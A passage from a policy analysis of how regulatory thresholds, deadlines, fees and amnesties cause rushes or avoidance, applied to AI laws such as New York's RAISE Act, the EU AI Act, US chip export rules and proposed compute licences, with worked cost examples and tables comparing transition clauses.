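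Milestones can also encourage wasteful activity. A firm that is two satellites short of a milestone has a reason to launch cheap ones that barely work, much as cement companies made extra clinker to keep their free permits. The authority has to define use carefully, for example by requiring a satellite that can transmit on the frequencies in the filing.

### Different start dates for large and small firms

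Staggered filing dates reduce crowding. Suppose an office can decide 100 applications a month and 1,200 firms need a decision. If all of them file on the same day, the last firm waits a year. If the largest 300 file first and another 300 follow every three months, the office finishes each group before the next arrives and nobody waits more than three months. Firms then have less reason to file early to get ahead of others. Starting with the largest firms also covers most of the activity first and gives smaller firms time to learn from larger firms' mistakes.

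The EU chemicals law staggered its deadlines by tonnage, but firms had to pre-register to use the later ones, which gave them a reason to file. A government can avoid this by giving every small firm the later date automatically. The authority then loses an early list of covered firms, which was one reason for pre-registration.

Size bands also create new thresholds. If duties costing €50 a year apply to firms above 100 units from 2031 and to smaller ones from 2033, a firm that would otherwise choose 106 units saves €50 a year by shrinking to 100, at a cost of €18, so it shrinks for two years and then grows back. Customers may meanwhile move to smaller suppliers that do not yet have to meet the standard. Measuring size over years that ended before the announcement stops firms from shrinking to join a later group, but it does not stop customers from moving. And if small firms are the most dangerous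 ones, as they might be with explosives or untested medicines, starting with the largest is the wrong order.

### Permission that runs out

When a firm can keep selling while its application is pending, a time limit reduces what a hopeless application is worth. If the firm earns €10,000 a month and the queue lasts 18 months, such an application brings in €180,000. If provisional permission ends after six months, even if the application is still pending, it brings in €60,000. In 2022, Congress set a limit of this kind for synthetic nicotine, allowing at most 60 extra days of lawful sales.

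A fixed limit treats good and bad applications alike. If the office is slow, a firm that has done everything right has to close its production line and perhaps lay off staff. The authority could instead require progress, letting a firm keep its permission as long as it passed an early check and answered questions on time, say within 30 days. Any delay by the office would not count against the firm. With a check after three months, a firm whose application clearly lacks the required evidence would earn only €30,000, while a firm with a sound application would keep its permission.

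This depends on staff recognising bad applications quickly. A missing document is easy to spot, as it was in the copied e-cigarette filings, but a complete application for a harmful product may pass every check until the scientists read it. For products that could do serious damage in the meantime, a fixed limit is probably better, even though it will hurt some good firms. Either kind of limit also needs enforcement, which was missing for many e-cigarettes after September 2021.

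A smaller drawback of progress conditions is that firms may submit studies of little value just to show they are doing something, which gives the office more to read.

### When too few people come forward

The tools described so far are meant to reduce filings or early activity, but a register of weapons or illegal activity usually gets too few filings. The authority can make filing less risky by offering an amnesty for past offences or by promising not to use the data against the person who supplied it.

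The owner of the $2,000 rifle, who saw a 10 per cent chance of confiscation, faced an expected cost of $200 for registering and $50 for not registering. If the law forbids officials to use the register for confiscation, and the owner believes that this cuts the chance to 1 per cent, the expected cost of registering falls to $20 and the owner registers. If the owner believes that it cuts the chance only to 5 per cent, registering still costs $100, so the owner does not register. The protection therefore works only if owners trust it, and they know that a later legislature can repeal it.

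The US Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 offered an amnesty and barred the immigration service from using the information in an application against the applicant. People who had lived in the country illegally since before 1982 had a year from May 1987 to apply for legal status. They could start through a community organisation instead of a government office. About 3 million people applied under the act's two main programmes. It is not known how many would have applied without these protections, and legal status was a large reward in itself.

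Critics object that an amnesty leads people to expect another and so encourages more illegal activity. The 1986 law dealt with this partly by setting a look-back date almost five years before it passed, so nobody could qualify for the main programme by entering the country after hearing of it. Nash mentions immigration amnesties as closely related to retrospective allocation, and his warning also applies here, because someone who has seen one amnesty may come in the hope of another.

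An amnesty can also attract false claims if proof is easy to produce. The act's second programme was for people who had done at least 90 days of farm work in the year to May 1986. Farm workers often had few documents, so the government accepted fairly weak evidence. About 1.3 million people applied, far more than officials had expected, and many claims were probably false. Stricter proof requirements would have excluded some false claimants, but also genuine workers whose employers had paid them in cash.

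### Choosing between the tools

The effects of most of these tools have not been measured. The drone register has counts from before and after a small fee, but they show only how the timing of filings changed. The e-cigarette case shows how many filings a content check can remove, but not how many it deters. Studies of clam boats, cement plants and woodpeckers measured the damage that badly chosen dates and thresholds can do. None tested a remedy, so the case for look-back dates and freezes rests mainly on economic reasoning that courts have found persuasive.

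| Tool | Rush it reduces | What it may worsen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back date | Expanding to earn a larger share | Earlier expansion by people who expect such dates; lobbying over the years that count | Models and court reasoning; wide use in US fisheries |
| Interim freeze | Finishing under the old rules | A rush before the freeze, if officials announce it in advance | Court reasoning |
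| Short notice | Moving large projects forward | Last-minute crowding; firms that cannot comply in time | Separate cases, with no comparison |
| Fees and deposits | Protective registration | Token use to recover a deposit; fewer small applicants | Drone counts for a $5 fee; argument for deposits |
| Minimum content | Mass filing for products that do not exist | Copied paperwork; exclusion of new products | Large-scale refusals of e-cigarette filings |
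| Milestones | Holding rights without using them | Token or hurried activity just before each milestone | ITU rules cut unused rights; effect on new filings unmeasured |
| Start dates by size | Crowding and racing for a place in the queue | Bunching just below each size limit | Arithmetic; use in the EU chemicals law |
| Expiring or conditional permission | Weak applications that buy time | Closure of good firms when the office is slow; filler studies | Argument; a US law on synthetic nicotine |
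| Amnesty and limits on data use | None; it increases declarations where too few people file | False claims; activity in the hope of another amnesty | High numbers of applications in 1987–88, with no comparison |

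## AI laws that already combine a threshold with a deadline

Several AI laws pair a threshold with a start date, and most have separate terms for models or chips that already exist. There is little evidence so far of companies rushing to beat these dates.

| Law | Threshold | Dates | Maximum penalty | Existing models or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Registration due and duties begin on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Covered, but need no release report unless substantially modified |
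| California SB 53 | Same as New York | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Presumed "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Depends on use, not compute | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | Same as above | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |
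| US chip export rule of January 2025 | A cap on processing power for each country; 10^26 operations for model weights | Compliance due 15 May 2025; withdrawn two days earlier | Twice the value of the deal; prison for wilful violations | Exports counted towards the caps from 1 January 2025 |

### New York's register of AI developers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). The law covers developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or have begun a run they intend to take past that total. Under the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting training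 into a first run of 9 × 10^25 operations and further training of 2 × 10^25.

The heavier duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', was above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and file a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company also has to list everyone who has owned at least 5 per cent of it in the past five years. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model (one above the compute threshold) in New York without a current statement.

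The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, giving companies 52 days to file (Infobae, 2026). Infobae and The Paypers (2026) both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register, but neither reports that any company has registered. The office in charge has to publish a list of filers, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, so the names should eventually become public.

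That list will probably be short. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* named five companies that the June 2025 version would cover: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A few more may qualify by now, including foreign ones, since the law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state. But reaching 10^26 operations is expensive. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would need about 290 days, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

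Each developer also files one statement, however many models it has, so even if ten developers all filed on December 31, the office would have ten forms to process. In the chemicals and e-cigarette rushes, some companies filed for thousands of products each.

### Why an unsure company might not register

Filing in New York costs large developers much more than completing the form, because they must share the cost of running the office. The state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Split equally among ten developers, that would be $1.04 million each. The law calls only for "pro rata shares", so the actual division may differ.

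This could discourage protective registration. A bank or retailer with revenue above $500 million might fine-tune another company's very large model and be unsure whether that makes it a developer. National Law Review (2026) advises companies to look closely at such cases. As the eleventh filer, the firm would pay a share of about $945,000. If it didn't file and the state later found it was covered, it might owe the same share plus a $1 million penalty. On those figures, it should file only if it sees about an even chance of being covered, whereas one chance in 2,500 was enough to justify filing the €20 form in the earlier example. The firm would do better to ask the office or a lawyer first.

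The cost sharing also gives registered developers a reason to report rivals that should have filed. If ten companies were registered, adding an eleventh would save each of them about $95,000.

The consequences of not filing are less clear. The disclosure provisions allow a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, according to National Law Review. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The ban on operating without a statement could cost companies far more, but a state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against those that do not register, The Paypers reports. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, which may have made the larger penalties seem more likely.

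A company with revenue just above $500 million has a reason to get below the line, much as drone makers kept their drones below 250 grams. Revenue in 2026 decides its status in 2027, so it could delay a large invoice from December to January. For a year, it would avoid registration, the office's costs, and the $1 million and $3 million penalties, which apply only to large developers. But it would have to do the same again the next year, which is difficult for a growing business. So few companies are above the compute threshold that one or two just under $500 million would not be good evidence of bunching.

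### Releasing a model before the state laws begin

A developer could also avoid New York's transparency report by releasing a model in December 2026 instead of January 2027. The state requires the report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model already on the market does not need one. The other duties, including the 72-hour limit for reporting serious safety incidents, apply to both old and new models.

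An early release would save very little, because a developer can satisfy the requirement with a system card, the technical and safety document that large developers usually publish with a new model. It also has to publish a similar report in California. S in the earlier formula for acting early is therefore close to zero, and few companies would move a launch to avoid reposting a document.

California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds as New York but allows 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. It also protects whistleblowers and does not require registration. New York's amendment made the two laws more alike, partly by replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent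 audits of safety compliance. An audit costs more than a release report, but it covers how the company manages safety, so releasing a model a few weeks early would probably not avoid it.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, all shortly before the California law took effect. The timing is weak evidence of a rush to avoid the law, because the companies were competing closely and published safety documents with these models anyway.

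### The EU's two-year extension for older models

The EU AI Act has a much lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings the extra duties described earlier. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, but must still notify. Notifying early has no benefit, so there is no reason to expect a rush of notices.

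The date of release matters more. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model released on 1 August 2025 therefore had two more years to comply than one released the next day. Of the laws discussed here, this one offers the clearest reward for early release.

The extension may also cover later versions of a model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat later versions that a developer builds from the same main training run as part of the same model. A developer with a model on the market in July could therefore try to keep improving it under the extension instead of training a new one. How far this works depends on which updates the Commission treats as new models.

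The release dates around the cut-off do not suggest a rush. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the extension. A company that valued two extra years highly would surely have tried to launch a week earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, but this is weaker evidence because the model updated one from May and may have qualified for the extension anyway. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in time to qualify, but we can infer little about the company's reasons from a single launch three weeks before the cut-off.

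The extension was probably worth less than it seems. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so even new models carried no risk of a fine for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which covers much of the work the extension postponed. And developers replace their leading models so often that few would still need the extension in its second year.

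These examples cannot rule out a smaller effect, since a developer may have released a minor model early or launched in Europe sooner than it otherwise would have. To find out, researchers would need to compare release dates in the EU and elsewhere over several years, including those of smaller companies, for which the paperwork is a larger share of costs.

### High-risk systems and a postponed cut-off

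The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system does, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and have no compute threshold. The rules were due to begin in August 2026 for most of these uses, and a year later for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The rules don't apply to most systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design stays the same. The postponement also moved the cut-off date, so suppliers have another 16 or 12 months to sell systems that qualify for this more lenient treatment.

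This gives a supplier a reason to hurry a product to market before the cut-off, and afterwards to avoid improvements large enough to bring it under the rules. Suppose compliance would cost €300,000 and a redesign would bring in €200,000 of extra profit. The supplier would make the redesign if the product were already covered, but not if it were exempt. A rule meant to make software safer could therefore leave customers with older versions for years.

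The postponement also meant that anyone who hurried to finish by August 2026 had done so unnecessarily, like the investment advisers who filed early before the SEC moved their deadline. Suppliers had some warning, since the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Nobody appears to have counted product launches around the original date, so the number of suppliers who hurried is unknown.

### The export rule that counted earlier shipments

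On 13 January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips worldwide. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies kept almost unrestricted access to the chips, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The framework capped access for each country in the large middle group, which included India, Poland and Singapore, for 2025 to 2027.

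The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed each country roughly 50,000 of them. The department would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them above it. A separate exemption let each buyer in the middle group import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

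Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication. However, the department counted exports towards the country caps from 1 January, according to the official page on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That date fell 12 days before the announcement, so it worked as a look-back date.

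The look-back date would have removed the gain from a modest rush to import chips, but not from a very large one. Suppose buyers in one country wanted 80,000 chips by the end of 2027. If they had imported 30,000 before 15 May, the cap would have let them import only 20,000 more, for a total of 50,000. If they had imported 70,000 before that date, they would already have had those chips, and the cap could only have stopped them from buying more.

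Companies within a country also had a reason to buy before their competitors. If one imported 40,000 chips in March, the others had only 10,000 left to share, apart from the small yearly exemption. Large data-centre operators could avoid this competition by applying for approved status, which gave them separate allowances but required them to accept strict security conditions.

Some buyers had more than four months' notice. Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025) notes that Bloomberg reported on 14 October 2024, seven months before compliance was due, that officials were discussing caps on chip sales. A buyer that acted on that report could have taken delivery before the counting began in January.

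Whether the rule would ever apply was much harder to judge. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. The law firm Gibson Dunn expected enough of it to survive that it advised companies to start planning, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Any buyer that had paid extra for early delivery to avoid the caps had not needed to, because they never took effect.

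The number of chips that buyers ordered early is unknown. Nvidia's revenue was $44.1 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, up 69 per cent on a year earlier, and rose to $46.7 billion in the next quarter. A large rush of early purchases would normally be followed by a dip, but fast-growing demand could have hidden one, and the withdrawal of the rule let the same customers continue buying. Customers also had other reasons to order that spring, including a new generation of chips and the threat of US tariffs. The revenue figures are also worldwide, so they would not show a rush confined to a few countries.

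### Chinese orders ahead of other export rules

The best evidence of early chip buying comes from China and concerns US export controls rather than AI laws. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US restrictions. Nvidia had slowed these chips down to comply with the 2022 controls. About $1 billion of the chips were due in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. The worldwide shortage caused by ChatGPT's success also gave the companies a reason to order a lot.

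The restrictions came that October, initially with 30 days' notice, but within a week the US government told Nvidia that the limits on its main data-centre chips applied immediately. An order gave no protection unless the chips had already shipped, so the deliveries planned for 2024 came too late. Companies had to get their chips shipped before the rule took effect, which is much harder than filing a form because it depends on the manufacturer's capacity. Ending the notice period early also left no time for a last wave of shipments.

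In April 2025 the government gave no notice when it required a licence for the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in that quarter before the requirement, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Fear of new controls may have increased these sales. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek also released a very popular model in January, which raised demand for chips to run it. The two causes can't be separated using sales figures alone.

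Licence approvals can be an even poorer guide to purchases. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped. Buyers may have sought approval just in case, as companies did with the EU chemicals form, but politics in either country could also have held up chips they wanted.

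Members of Congress want to add tighter chip controls to the yearly defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The prospect of a ban would normally encourage buyers to hurry, but Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has halted H200 shipments to the country. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, which lets them train a model without importing anything. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict this practice. An early rush to rent would appear in the data centres' accounts but not in customs records.

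### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might continue without Obernolte.

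If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expects pressure for such laws to continue but considers their timing uncertain because a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress.

The July version uses the same compute threshold as New York and adds two higher tiers, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over the past 36 months. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to register with a new federal official and be audited yearly. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model.

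The three-year measure would be harder to manipulate than New York's single year of revenue. A developer that had spent $900 million in the past two years could stay below the $1 billion line only by spending less than $100 million in the third. The revenue condition is easier to avoid, because a company that had spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay out of the large tier. Such a company might gain by postponing its first product, though this would probably matter only to a company with little to sell anyway.

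Trahan's summary gives no start date and no terms for existing models, so it is too early to say whether the bill would reward an early release. Developers might publish more reports than they need to, though. They would have to report on substantially modified models, but the official would have 180 days to define substantial modification. If the duty began before the definition was ready, cautious developers would publish a report for every update.

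The bill might also cause a rush to hire verifiers. Each very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation, and the rules for granting those licences would have the same 180-day timetable. If only two organisations had licences when the duty began and each could take on two clients, a fifth developer would have nobody to hire. Developers would then have a reason to reserve a verifier early, perhaps before they knew whether they would need one.

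Until Congress decides, companies also have to guess which state duties will last. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on AI developers, which gave companies a reason to put off expensive preparations for Illinois's audits. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text is not yet public. The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027, and a company that waited for Congress would probably miss that deadline.

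## How a compute licence could avoid a rush

New York's register and the July version of the FRONTIER Act let developers train a model without prior permission, while several other proposals would require it. No country appears to have licensed AI computing by size, so predictions about how owners would behave before licensing took effect have to be based on arithmetic and experience in other industries.

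The closest precedent is the reporting duty in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### Proposals for licences and registers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, and license advanced systems below that level. Companies would need a federal charter to build the licensed systems and approval to release them, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill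 would start with a pause, during which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would last until a new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal focuses on the release of AI models. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would ban anyone who has not complied from deploying a model and set a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to its text on Congress.wiki. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead license companies based on their value, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

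The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the strictest thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt that could last decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a milder plan, the Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would begin with notices to the US government and could end with members denying the best chips to countries that don't join.

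| Proposal | Threshold | Requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | Charter to develop, approval to release | Pause until the new department is ready |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 10^26 operations | Government testing before deployment | Testing programme within 90 days of enactment |
| Jayapal's framework | Company value of $1 billion | Approval by Congress, or by a new authority for smaller companies | Reapproval every 10 years |
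| Draft treaty | 10^22 operations for a run; more than 16 H100s or their equivalent for a cluster | Approval and monitoring; no new training above 10^24 | Stages, starting with transparency measures |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large data centres and large cloud jobs | Notice to the US government | Stages, starting with notices |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives no start date for the pause. Even if the pause began the day the president signed the bill, developers would have had months of warning. The sponsors announced their plans on 3 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and the bill was still in committee in November.

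Sanders also proposed a moratorium on large AI data centres in March 2026. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes an immediate ban on starting or continuing construction or upgrades. The ban on continuing construction would stop a developer from securing a project by laying foundations while Congress debated.

Jayapal's threshold would be easier to avoid than one based on compute. A start-up worth $900 million could keep training while it put off a funding round that would value it at $1.1 billion. Her framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

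None of these US proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. By the reasoning from fisheries, a remote chance of a rule justifies only a little extra activity, so a rush is unlikely now.

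### The case for asking first, and the case against

The main argument for licensing is that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* compares AI with a chemical plant. If the plant explodes, insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims, so the law can deal with much of the harm afterwards. If a model could cause more harm than any fund could cover, the government has to be able to stop it beforehand.

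Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, the government must control how people run it as well as controlling training. That would be more intrusive than licensing a few large training runs.

Opponents think officials would block or delay useful technology. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the Hawley and Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The magazine argues that the United States would lose its lead because of time spent on compliance. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Losing the lead is therefore a stronger objection to a strict national licence than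 to an international one.

Compute is also a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, support compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, but argue that a threshold alone should not usually determine which safety measures a developer must take. A licence would fit this advice if it used the size of a training run to trigger an evaluation rather than to approve or refuse the run.

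Licensing can also protect incumbents, mainly through delay. A $5 million fee would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run. But a newcomer that had leased 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day, would pay nearly $1.2 billion while waiting eight months for a decision. It could not use the chips for a large run in that time, though it may recover some of the money by subletting them. An existing operator with the right to continue would lose nothing while the newcomer waited. How much a licence protects incumbents therefore depends heavily on its transition terms.

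### How much training fits into a notice period

The hardware method for estimating training compute also works for a notice period:

C = N × f × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, f is each chip's top speed in operations a second, u is the share of that speed reached in practice and t is the time in seconds. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent use, does 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A 180-day notice period is long enough for six such runs.

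Larger clusters are much faster. In 2025 xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips of roughly this speed. Newer sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, which could supply 500,000 chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling. The latest chips are also about 2.5 times as fast. The last row of the table uses these assumptions and does not describe a particular site.

| Cluster | Chips | Top speed per chip | Time to reach 10^26 | Total in 180 days |
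|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100,000 | 10^15 | 29 days | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Colossus in 2025 | 200,000 | 10^15 | 14 days | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Assumed gigawatt site | 500,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.3 days | 7.8 × 10^27 |

A developer with the gigawatt site could train one model with up to 78 times the threshold amount of compute and finish before the licence applied. It would be unlikely to train 78 separate models. These figures are approximate because clusters run at varying shares of their top speed. At 30 per cent instead of 40, the example cluster would need 39 days for each run.

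Owners can also add chips while they wait. If the example cluster grew steadily from 100,000 to 200,000 chips over the 180 days, it would average 150,000 and could complete nine runs instead of six.

Shortening the notice period would not solve this. To prevent the gigawatt site from finishing a run of 10^26 operations, the government would have to give less than three days' notice, which is too little time to arrange a safety test. For the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's threshold of 10^25, the notice would have to be under six hours. The rule therefore has to specify what happens to training that is already under way or finished.

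### Two versions of one licence

Suppose a government announces on 1 January 2030 that, from 30 June, anyone with more than 10,000 AI chips will need a licence to run them. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations will need a second licence, which requires a safety evaluation. The government also caps the country's licensed chips at 1 million. Five companies have 200,000 chips each at the announcement. The table gives two versions of the transition terms and the experience elsewhere that suggests each change.

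| Risk | Weak clause | Better clause | Inferred from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips to raise a quota | Shares depend on chips held on 29 June | Shares depend on a census of chips held on 1 January | Fisheries |
| Starting runs early | Runs begun before 30 June are exempt | Duties cover later training and release as well | Building moratoria |
| Speculative applications | Applicants can do everything until refused; licences last for good | No large new runs while waiting; unused licences lapse | E-cigarettes and satellites |
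| Undeclared clusters | Owners declare themselves, and a late declaration is a crime | The office starts from sales records, and late declarers get lenient terms | Gun registers |

Under the weak clause for quotas, a company gains by buying chips in the spring. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 50,000 extra chips would cost $1.6 billion. If no other company bought extra chips, the purchase would let the company run 238,000 chips instead of 200,000. If all five companies bought 50,000 extra, their gains would cancel out and the country would have 250,000 idle chips that cost nearly $8 billion. The companies could sell those chips abroad, so the chips would not be a complete waste, unlike fishing boats brought back for a season.

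The government could remove the reward for rushing by basing quotas on a census of the hardware each company had at a look-back date, set before the rule was announced. Each company would list its chips by serial number, site and delivery date, and the licence office would check the list against manufacturers' shipping records. The census would count only delivered chips, because a company could otherwise claim a quota for orders it later cancelled. The government could also avoid the problem by having no cap, since a licence meant only to make training safer does not need one.

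A census would be less useful against early training runs. With a weak clause, a developer could start a run on 29 June and leave it going for a year. The 100,000-chip cluster would then do almost 13 times the threshold amount of computation without a licence.

Exempting only runs that finish before 30 June would leave another gap. After pre-training, the main training run, developers improve a model with further training on examples or feedback. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve a model as much as increasing its pre-training compute 5 to 20 times, although in 2024 the further training usually took only about 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. After a run of 10^26 operations, that 1 per cent would take the example cluster seven hours. Developers have since used far more compute for this stage, but they could still finish pre-training before the start date and make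 much of the improvement afterwards.

The better clause applies the duties to any further training of a model above the threshold, and to its release. A developer with a run in progress on 30 June could continue for 60 days if it had notified the office, but it would have to pass the safety evaluation before releasing the model, so it would gain little by starting early. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A threshold that high would not, by itself, cover the seven hours of improvement in the example.

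Tying a licence's duties to a model's release can cause a different rush. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop developers from deploying unreleased systems during the pause, so a developer with a nearly finished model would gain by releasing it the week before the pause. That could be worse than starting a training run early, because the developer might cut testing short. To remove this incentive, the licence could require models already on the market to undergo a safety evaluation within, say, six months, while customers continue to use them. The licence should also count a company's internal use as release, or a developer could use an untested model for its own research indefinitely.

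Speculative applications would probably be few, because only large owners need a licence, but each could be worth a lot. If the 100,000 chips earn their rental value of $4.8 million a day, provisional permission during an 18-month queue is worth about $2.6 billion, even to a company whose application is certain to fail. Ending that permission after a 30-day check would reduce this to $144 million, which is still far more than an application would cost.

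A better rule would limit what applicants can do while they wait. They could keep serving customers with existing models but not start a training run above the threshold. Most of the danger comes from new models, and most customers would notice no difference. Newcomers and incumbents would also wait on nearly equal terms for permission to train, which partly answers the objection about protecting incumbents.

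If unused licences lapse, companies that applied just in case will lose them. However, satellite operators can keep their rights by launching something cheap, and a developer might start an unnecessary training run to keep a licence. Few would do this often, given the cost, but a safety law should not reward it at all. The office could let a company hand back an unused training licence and reapply later without losing its place. For the cluster licence, the office could count installed chips as use, even if they are not training anything.

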